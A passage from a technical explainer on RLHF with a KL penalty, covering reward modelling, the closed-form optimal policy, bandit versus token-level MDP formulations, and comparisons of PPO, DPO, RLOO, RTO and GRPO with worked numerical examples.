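# RLHF with two agents under a KL penalty: single-step and multi-step formulations

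## The objective for one model: reward minus a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge, such as writing a good summary. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good responses. They then show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and train a second model, the reward model, on their choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

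The reward model used in that last stage is only an estimate of what people like, so a language model trained only to maximize its score ends up producing responses that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. When they train two models together, each usually has an objective of this form, so it is useful to state the single-model objective precisely.

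### From comparisons to scores

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people asked for numerical scores struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Its labellers picked the best of four responses; most later work uses pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. The record contains the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, but not how much better y_w was.

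The Bradley–Terry model turns such records into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to y' depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) over the recorded comparisons. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. This is logistic regression on the difference in rewards. The reward model is normally a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

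The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot fix a zero point. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not tell us which response is better unless some convention ties the prompts together. The model also assumes that preferences are broadly transitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real people violate this assumption. Cycles of preference need a model without a reward, which becomes important once two policies compete.

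### The policy, the reference and the distance between them

A policy, written π, is the probability distribution from which a model draws its output, so π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities, but for now we can treat the whole response as one unit. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model against which developers measure change. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts.

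The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under π than under π_ref. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical response from the new model is about 22,000 (e^10) times likelier under that model than under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can be estimated by sampling from the current model and averaging the differences in log-probability, without summing over all possible responses.

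The order of the two arguments matters. If π gives two responses probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 while π_ref gives each 0.5, then KL(π, π_ref) is 0.33 and KL(π_ref, π) is 0.43. RLHF uses the first direction, which heavily penalizes responses that π_ref would rarely produce and gives an infinite penalty for those it would never produce. The penalty for dropping responses that π_ref does produce is small by comparison. If π drops one of two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats, in this direction and infinite in the other.

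### Why there is a penalty

The main reason for the penalty is that a reward model is reliable only near the text on which people compared responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Policies that had moved a little from the reference wrote better summaries. As policies moved further, labellers preferred their summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The reward model was an early version, and a better one would presumably hold up for longer, but Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. The experiment is good evidence that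 moving too far from the reference is harmful, but weaker evidence that KL divergence is the best way to measure that distance.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a second reason for the KL penalty, which would hold even if the reward model were perfect. A policy that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak et al. argue that a full distribution also carries information about how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor, though they grant that there is a case for wanting only the best response in a task like translation.

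Sometimes the penalty also preserves qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a story's continuation, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include the penalty as of 2026, but that many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers. This is consistent with the first reason for the penalty, since a checker of final answers is less likely than a learned reward to fail on unfamiliar text, though using a checker does not affect the second reason.

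### The objective and its optimum

Put together, the objective is

J(π) = E_x ( E_y r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) ),

where E_x averages over prompts from a dataset, E_y averages over responses drawn from π, and the KL coefficient β is the price of one nat. An equivalent reading gives each sampled response a modified reward,

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

and maximises its average. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the score usually arrives at the end of the response while the penalty is spread over its tokens.

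This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in full. Assume that the policy can take any distribution at each prompt, so that each prompt is a separate problem. Since r equals β·log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective at prompt x becomes

−β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

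π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting π* back in gives

J at prompt x = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, with value β log Z(x). Any other policy falls short of this value by β times its divergence from π*. Over a dataset, the optimal value is the average of β log Z(x) across prompts.

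Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and training updates the prior using that evidence.

Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under the reference, with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, Z = 0.5·e² + 0.5 = 4.19, so the optimal policy gives the better response probability 3.69 / 4.19 = 0.88. The optimal value is 0.5·log 4.19 = 0.717. Direct calculation agrees, since the expected reward is 0.881, the divergence is 0.328 nats, and 0.881 − 0.5·0.328 = 0.717. If the policy stays at the reference, the objective is 0.5. If it always gives the better response, the objective is 1 − 0.5·0.693 = 0.653. This is below the optimum because moving the probability from 0.88 to 1 raises the penalty more than it raises the expected reward.

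| β | Probability of the better response | KL from the reference (nats) | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.931 |

As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference and the value falls towards 0.5, the reference's average reward. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy's probability of choosing the better response approaches 1, and so does the value.

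The optimum depends on the reference as well as the reward. With β = 0.5 and the same rewards as before, if the reference gives the better response a probability of only 0.01, the optimum gives it about 0.07. The rewards still multiply its odds by e², or about 7.4, but the odds start much lower. If the reference gives a response probability zero, the optimum does too, whatever the response's reward.

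The formula also implies that adding a constant to every reward at a prompt raises the optimal value by that constant but doesn't change π*, so the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry model doesn't affect the optimal policy. This policy depends on the reward only through r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect on it as halving β, and values of β from different experiments are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues standardised their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy for a similar reason. Even so, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they fixed a target divergence instead, 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing, and adjusted β during training to reach it.

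### Getting there by training

Training is still necessary when the formula for the optimum is known, because the formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many responses to list. On a small test problem, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million continuations of training, their policy was still well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, and a real run may stop some way before reaching it.

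*Direct Preference Optimization* avoids computing Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z(x) cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The more common method in reinforcement learning is the policy gradient. The model samples responses, and the training algorithm raises the log-probability of those that score above a baseline and lowers it for those that score below, in proportion to the difference. The gradient of J is the average of ( R(x,y) − b(x) ) · ∇log π(y|x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and b(x) is the baseline, for instance the mean score of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less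 noisy. It does not change the average gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so ∇log π(y|x) averages to zero over responses drawn from π. In the two-response example, training starts at the reference, where the modified rewards are 1 and 0. With a baseline of 0.5, the better response becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. When the better response reaches probability 0.88, both modified rewards equal 0.717, so the average gradient is zero. In general, every response has the same modified reward at the optimum, β log Z(x).

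The objective leaves three choices open. The first is how many decisions a response contains. The derivation treated a response as a single action, but a model produces it token by token, or over several turns of conversation. The second is the number of agents. Here r(x,y) depended on one model's output, but if a second model is also being trained, the reward or even the prompt may depend on what that model does. The third is what to average over. A training run has to combine prompts, tokens, agents and successive versions of a policy into one number, and different ways of combining them can favour different policies.

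## One decision or many: the bandit and MDP formulations

Because a language model writes token by token but usually receives one score for the finished response, researchers can describe the same training run in two ways. In the bandit formulation, the model makes a single decision for each prompt by choosing the whole response. In the Markov decision process (MDP) formulation, it makes a decision at every token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats the choice of states, actions, rewards and stopping rule as a separate component of training, alongside exploration and learning.

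In ordinary RLHF, the two formulations have the same optimal policy. Their optimal policies differ when the objective discounts later rewards, or when a user or tool may reply unpredictably. Even where the optimal policy is the same, researchers disagree about which formulation leads to better training.

### The two formulations side by side

In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the complete response.

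In an MDP, the agent acts repeatedly. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s', whose probability depends only on s and a. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level version for language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the transition appends the new token to the text.

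| | Bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy observes | The prompt x | The state s_t: the prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | The whole response y | The next token |
| Transition | None; the episode ends | The text grows by one token, with certainty |
| Horizon | One step | Up to H tokens, or until an end-of-sequence token |
| Reward | r(x,y), once | r(s_t,a_t) at each step, usually zero before the last |

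The MDP objective adds up rewards and penalties over the steps:

J(π) = E Σ_t γ^(t−1) · ( r(s_t,a_t) − β · KL(π(·|s_t), π_ref(·|s_t)) ).

Here π(·|s_t) is the model's distribution over the next token, and E averages over prompts and over the trajectories that π produces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, except when γ = 1 and all steps count equally.

In practice, developers mix the two formulations. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, treats tokens as actions and learns a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a partial response. But only the end-of-sequence token receives the reward model's score, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues explain in *Back to Basics* (2024). Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction to learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise it token by token.

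### Why the penalties are equal

Since both models' probabilities for a response are products of token probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ).

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. On the right, take one term and average first over the token y_t while holding the state s_t fixed. The result is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that state. Averaging over the states that π reaches then gives

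KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) = E Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t), π_ref(·|s_t)).

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It also holds for responses of different lengths, because we can pad the shorter ones with a blank token that both models produce with probability 1 after the end, which adds nothing to either side. The next section covers the harder problem of estimating the sum from samples.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to show that the two formulations are equivalent when γ = 1, the token rewards add up to r(x,y), and the transitions are deterministic, so that the agent's choices alone determine the final text. Every policy then scores the same under both objectives. Since any distribution over responses factors into next-token distributions, the two problems also have the same set of possible policies, and therefore the same optimum.

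### Finding the optimum token by token

The bandit optimum multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. To find the same policy in the MDP, one works backwards from the end. At the last token, the agent faces a one-step problem of the kind already solved, so the same formula applies with tokens in place of responses. One step earlier, the agent faces another such problem, in which the "reward" of a token includes the best value attainable after it. This gives the soft Bellman recursion, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, state in essentially this form:

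Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V(s) is a "soft" maximum of Q(s,a) over actions, and it lies between the average of Q(s,a) under the reference policy and the highest Q(s,a). V is zero once the response has ended.

To check that this recovers the bandit optimum, take the logarithm of π*/π_ref at each token and add up. Each token contributes r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and the intermediate values cancel, leaving

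β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − V(x).

Rearranged, this is the bandit formula, with V(x) equal to β log Z(x).

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference gives each option probability 0.5. Only the response AC earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β = 0.5. After A, the agent faces the two-response problem of the previous section, so V = 0.717. After B, all rewards are zero, so V = 0. At the start, V = 0.5 · log(0.5·e^(0.717/0.5) + 0.5) = 0.477. The optimal policy writes A with probability 0.81 and then C with probability 0.88, so AC has probability 0.71. The bandit formula gives the same probability directly, as e² / (e² + 3). The divergence between the response distributions is 0.468 nats, which, by the chain rule, is the sum of 0.203 from the first token and an average of 0.265 from the second.

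### Discounting and token-level rewards

With a discount factor below 1, the two formulations have different optima. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to two correct answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 200, each with reward 1, and the first token determines which one the model writes. With β = 0.5 and no discounting, the optimum gives each answer probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the reward shrinks to 0.91 for the short answer and 0.14 for the long one, so discounting raises the short answer's optimal probability to 0.83 even though the original rewards are equal.

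Discounting also changes the balance between reward and penalty from token to token. A final reward at token T has weight γ^(T−t) relative to the penalty at token t, so the reward has less influence on early tokens, which stay closer to the reference. Brown and colleagues include γ in their general objective but always set it to 1 for language models, and Ahmadian and colleagues describe the same setting for PPO.

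An MDP with token-level rewards has the same optimum as a bandit whose reward is the sum of those token rewards, because the state records every earlier token and the sum is therefore a function of the finished response. Token-level rewards alone do not distinguish the two formulations. Changing the rewards can change the optimum only if it changes their sum for some response.

In the two-token example, a developer might reward each token with the chance of eventual success if the reference wrote the rest. A would earn 0.5, since half of its continuations succeed, and C would then earn 1. The response AC would total 1.5, but AD would total 0.5 while BC and BD would total 0, even though all three fail. The developer could instead reward each token with the change in the chance of success. That chance starts at 0.25, so A earns 0.25 and B loses 0.25. After A, C earns 0.5 and D loses 0.5. AC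 then totals 0.75 and every other response totals −0.25, which preserves the original gap of 1 between AC and the rest.

The chance of success after an action is a Q-function, and the change in that chance is an advantage function. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step-by-step reward, while a Q-function can lead to worse policies. The advantage works because it is a case of potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a function of the state. Over a whole response, everything added cancels except the first and last values of Φ. If Φ is zero at the end, the total reward of every response to the prompt shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same.

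It can be unclear whether an algorithm sums its token rewards. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) trains a policy on a preference model's score for the whole response, and assigns that score to each token as its reward. Summing these rewards would multiply the score by the length of the response and so encourage long answers. If the algorithm uses the score only as a common weight on the log-probabilities of all the tokens, the update is the same as for a bandit.

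Developers also need a source of token-level rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a checker of final answers is reliable but does not show which steps helped. Models that score individual steps provide this information, but they require training and may be biased or easy to exploit.

### Random replies

So far, the agent has written everything in the trajectory. In a conversation, a user writes part of it, and when an agent calls a tool, the tool's output enters the text. From the agent's point of view these replies are random, and the recursion needs an average over them:

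Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E V(s'),

where E averages over the possible next states. This average makes the bandit formula wrong.

Suppose that a model can either "ask" the user a question or "answer" at once. Asking leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, depending on the reply. Answering gives 0.5 for certain. The reference chooses each with probability 0.5, and β = 0.5. Applied to whole trajectories, the bandit formula multiplies the reference probability of each one by exp(r/β):

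| Trajectory | Probability under the reference | Reward | Weight after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, lucky reply | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 · e² = 1.85 |
| Ask, unlucky reply | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 · 1 = 0.25 |
| Answer | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 · e = 1.36 |

The two "ask" trajectories account for 2.10 of the total weight of 3.46, so the formula gives "ask" a probability of 0.61. The MDP recursion averages over the reply first, so both actions have Q = 0.5, and the optimal policy gives each a probability of 0.50.

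The tilted distribution also makes the lucky reply 88% likely once the agent has asked, but the agent cannot control the reply. If it asks with probability 0.61, the replies still split evenly and its expected reward is still 0.5. The KL penalty for departing from the reference then lowers its objective from 0.5 to 0.489. The error grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the formula gives "ask" a probability of 0.987, while the correct probability is still 0.50.

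If the agent itself chose between the two branches after "ask", and the reference gave each probability 0.5, then 0.61 would be correct. The agent could make the better branch more likely, and the value of having that choice would be the soft maximum, 0.717. The bandit formula assigns the same value when the user's coin toss decides the branch. Because the soft maximum of a random reward is never below its mean, the formula is systematically biased towards gambles.

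The chain rule still holds with random replies. A reply has the same probability whichever policy the agent follows, so that probability cancels from the log-ratio. Policy gradients on whole trajectories also remain valid, provided they adjust only the log-probabilities of the agent's own tokens. Random replies cause problems only for methods that treat the closed-form optimum as true of each trajectory, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). For this reason, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) restrict their results in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* to deterministic transitions, and say that the DPO objective is probably unsuitable for random ones without further changes.

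*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) gives the term that the formula omits. At each step, this term is the expected value of the next state minus its actual value. In the example, it is −0.5 after a lucky reply and +0.5 after an unlucky one. It averages to zero, but it is zero on every trajectory only if no transition is random.

### The case for treating tokens as actions

Zhong and colleagues argue that the MDP formulation is superior even for single responses, where the environment adds no randomness. They point out that PPO was designed for problems with a reward at each step, but RLHF gives a single score at the end. Researchers in other areas of reinforcement learning have found that such sparse rewards make learning harder, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason PPO often performs poorly on language models.

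Zhong and colleagues prove that token-level rewards can greatly reduce the number of responses a learner has to try. In their setting, the vocabulary has A tokens, each response has H tokens, and a strong language model acts as judge. The score of a whole response is the logarithm of its probability under the judge, and the reward of a token is the logarithm of that token's probability given the text before it, so the token rewards add up to the score. They assume that at least one response has probability A^(−ξ) or more, where ξ is usually much smaller than H. A learner given only the scores needs A^H samples to find the best response, while a learner given the token rewards needs A^(ξ+1), or A^H if that is smaller.

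The learner needs fewer samples because the probability of a text cannot rise as the text gets longer. Once the opening of a response has a probability below A^(−ξ), no continuation of it can be the best response, so the learner can rule out all of them at once. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, a response of 20 tokens and ξ = 2, the learner needs 1,000 samples instead of 10^20.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zhong and colleagues draw. It assumes that a learner given only whole-response scores learns nothing about one response from the score of another. Real language models generalise across responses, and they start from a reference model that already writes sensible text. The proof also compares per-token feedback with whole-response feedback. An agent that treats tokens as actions but sees only the final score does no better than a bandit, so the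 benefit comes from the extra information about each token.

Developers can obtain this information from ordinary comparisons. At the optimum, β·log(π*/π_ref) summed over tokens equals the reward minus a constant, so Zhong and colleagues treat each token's log-ratio as its reward. Because they do not know π*, they use a policy trained with DPO instead. In the two-token example, an ideal DPO policy would give A a reward of 0.24 and B a reward of −0.48 before the outcome is known. Rafailov and colleagues similarly conclude that, although DPO starts from the bandit formulation, the model it trains contains a token-level reward. They find that the model assigns some credit to individual tokens.

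However, comparisons of whole responses do not determine this division of credit. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the two totals, so any shaped version of the rewards fits the same data equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers in control problems usually assume a trajectory's reward is a sum over steps and let the fitting procedure distribute it. Actions that often occur in preferred trajectories then receive high rewards, though they may not be the actions that made people prefer those trajectories.

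Zhong and colleagues call their algorithm Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). It first trains a DPO policy, π_dpo. It then runs PPO with the token reward

β₁ · log( π_dpo / π_ref ) − β₂ · log( π / π_ref ),

and adds the score of an ordinary reward model at the last token, which helps to prevent very long or very short responses. For an idealised version, they prove that the gap to the optimal policy typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, if the data cover what the optimal policy does. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward. Xie and colleagues regard that growth as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem shows that RTO can learn from whole-response comparisons, but does not compare it with a bandit method.

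The experiments are more informative. Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a public preference dataset and measured its win rates on two benchmarks, with a language model as the judge. The win rates below adjust for the judge's bias towards long or elaborately formatted answers.

| Method | Where the rewards arrive | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward-model score at the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
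| DDPO | All of RTO's rewards at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's token rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | RTO's rewards at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | As RTO, but the total equals the reward-model score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

DDPO and RTO give any response the same total reward and differ only in when the agent receives it. RTO does much better than DDPO on both benchmarks, and it matches PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. RS-PPO subtracts the DPO contribution back out at the last token, so the total is just the reward model's score, and it does about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO reward helps mainly through reward shaping.

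Shaping leaves the optimum unchanged, so RS-PPO has the same optimal policy as a bandit method with the same score and penalty, and it evidently gets closer to a good policy. This is fairly strong evidence that early credit helps PPO, though it comes mostly from one model and one dataset. The gap between PPO and the other rows is harder to interpret because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion.

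### The case for one action per response

Ahmadian and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because the reward model scores only complete responses, transitions are deterministic and γ is 1, they treat the response as one action and use REINFORCE, the policy gradient described in the previous section.

The token-level policy gradient and the REINFORCE gradient are the same on average and differ only in how noisy they are. REINFORCE weights log π(y|x) by the reward of the whole response, minus a baseline. Because log π(y|x) is the sum of the token log-probabilities, every token gets the same weight. The token-level gradient instead weights each token's log-probability by the reward still to come, minus a baseline for that state. Leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the average gradient, because rewards from before a token was written do not affect that token's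 average gradient.

PPO reduces the noise further by replacing part of the observed reward with an estimate from its value function, which is called bootstrapping. Errors in the estimate bias the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this is a bad trade in RLHF, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, which keeps the noise low. The more they made PPO rely on its value function, the lower the reward it reached. PPO also clips large updates, but clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

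"Back to Basics" recommends REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and weights each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four responses earn 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first has a weight of 2 and the others −2/3 each. RLOO doesn't need a value function. With GPT-4 as judge, RLOO with four samples beat reference summaries of Reddit posts 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. For Llama-7B trained on dialogue, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO.

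These gaps overstate the advantage of the bandit view. RLOO had several samples per prompt to compare, and PPO's dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens against RLOO's 60.6, which suggests the PPO run went badly. A better comparison is between REINFORCE with a running-average baseline and a token-level policy gradient with a learned baseline. REINFORCE won 70.7% of comparisons on summaries and the token-level method won 70.4%. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. Modelling partial responses brought no benefit there, but it lowered win rates only slightly. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study intermediate rewards, so their results are compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that well-placed ones help.

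Brown and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. Their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to define

Q(s,a) = β · log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s).

The language model supplies π, and an additional output supplies V. Training minimises the squared difference between Q and an estimate of the penalised reward to come. Changing Q also changes the policy, so there is no separate policy update. Brown and colleagues prove that these updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO that penalises distance from the previous policy.

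With a 1-billion-parameter model, KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO, and a language-model judge preferred KLQ's responses on both summaries and dialogue. Initial tests also suggested that bootstrapping helped with one response per prompt, contrary to what Ahmadian and colleagues found with PPO. But the judge compared responses to only 32 prompts per dataset, and Brown and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

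In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) extend the bandit argument to the training of reasoning models. They examine group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses, standardises their rewards within the group, and assigns each response's standardised reward to all of its tokens. They argue that the MDP is "degenerate" and really a contextual bandit, because the state is just the list of past actions and the reward is spread evenly. With a checker that marks answers right or wrong, GRPO then resembles repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with positive weights on the right ones and negative weights on the wrong ones. On arithmetic benchmarks, this kind of fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

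The derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that clipping never applies, so the equivalence is looser for the objectives considered here. The equivalence is also less damaging than the title suggests, because a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards is already a weighted log-likelihood update. GRPO's estimator spreads credit evenly, but an MDP does not require this. Samineni and colleagues also blame the even spread, combined with division by response length, for responses growing longer during training, which is a question of loss aggregation.

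Jia and colleagues study how much a learner loses by seeing only each trajectory's total reward. They take a fixed dataset of trajectories and fit step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. They prove that learning from totals instead of step rewards increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Zhong and colleagues found an exponential gap, but under different assumptions. Jia and colleagues allow the learner to generalise, and require the dataset to cover the state-action pairs that the learned policy would visit.

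That requirement is hard to meet for text. In many MDPs, different trajectories pass through the same states, so a modest dataset can cover the pairs without covering every trajectory. In the token-level MDP, as Xie and colleagues point out, covering the pairs is no easier than covering the trajectories, because the last state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues' comparison still holds, but both kinds of learner may need a very large amount of data.

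The result also depends on the total being a sum. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step is correct, as in a mathematical proof. The amount of data needed for a task with H steps can then grow as 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps. If each step has an even chance of being right, nearly all trajectories fail, and the learner can't tell from a failure which step was wrong. The bandit formulation still defines the right objective for such tasks, but a learner that sees only the final result may be unable to optimise it in practice.

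### Phrases, reasoning steps and turns

An action can also be a phrase or a sentence. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the chain rule holds however one divides the response. The division doesn't change the total KL penalty or, under the conditions above, the optimal policy. It matters in practice because it determines where developers can attach rewards and value estimates.

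For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues use a reasoning step as the action. They first have the reference model complete many partial solutions, and train a critic to predict how often it succeeds from each. They then sample several next steps and compare their predicted success rates. A step with a higher rate than the average of its alternatives has a positive advantage, and training moves β·log(π/π_ref) towards that advantage. The critic stays fixed while the policy learns, which avoids the instability of training both together. Because the critic predicts success when the reference model finishes the solution, one round improves the policy but may not reach the multi-step optimum. Repeating the process improved the policy further. The method raised scores even for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model already trained with reinforcement learning.

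The steps that receive feedback can differ from the steps that count as actions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a scale on which a learner sees a correctness label every k steps. With k = 1, almost every step has a label, and once k reaches the length of the trajectory, only the outcome is labeled. Labeling every step is expensive because an expert or a formal verifier must check each one, so a developer might choose an intermediate k.

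In a conversation, the natural action is a turn, which is the longest stretch of text that the agent writes without interruption. Nothing random happens within a turn, so it can be treated as a bandit action with Q in place of the reward:

π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) · exp( (Q(s,y) − V(s)) / β ), with Q(s,y) = r(s,y) + E V(s').

Here s is the conversation so far, y is everything the agent writes in its turn, and E averages over the replies. This recursion gives the correct probability of 0.50 in the example of asking and answering. The recursion assumes that the distribution of replies stays fixed during training. If the replies come from a second model that is also learning, their distribution shifts, and the first agent no longer faces a fixed MDP.

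## What the averages in the training loss optimise

The stated objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, but in training the optimiser follows the gradient of a loss averaged over a batch of sampled tokens. The method of averaging can change which policy scores best.

GRPO, the group-based method from the previous section, shows where the differences arise. Most recent methods for training reasoning models build on it. In a group of G responses to a prompt, response i has the advantage

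A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ).

GRPO maximises the following objective, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, write out alongside its main variants:

J = E (1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t ( min( ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i ) − β·KL_t ).

T_i is the number of tokens in response i, and KL_t is an estimate of the KL divergence at token t. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1. Just after sampling, every ρ equals 1, so the reward part of the gradient is an average of A_i · ∇log π over tokens.

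This formula differs from the written objective in three ways. The standard deviation changes the weight of each prompt, the division by T_i changes the weight of each token, and the program differentiates a sampled estimate of the KL divergence instead of the divergence itself.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. The natural objective is the average of p over prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common algorithms instead maximise the average of h(p), where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights its samples.

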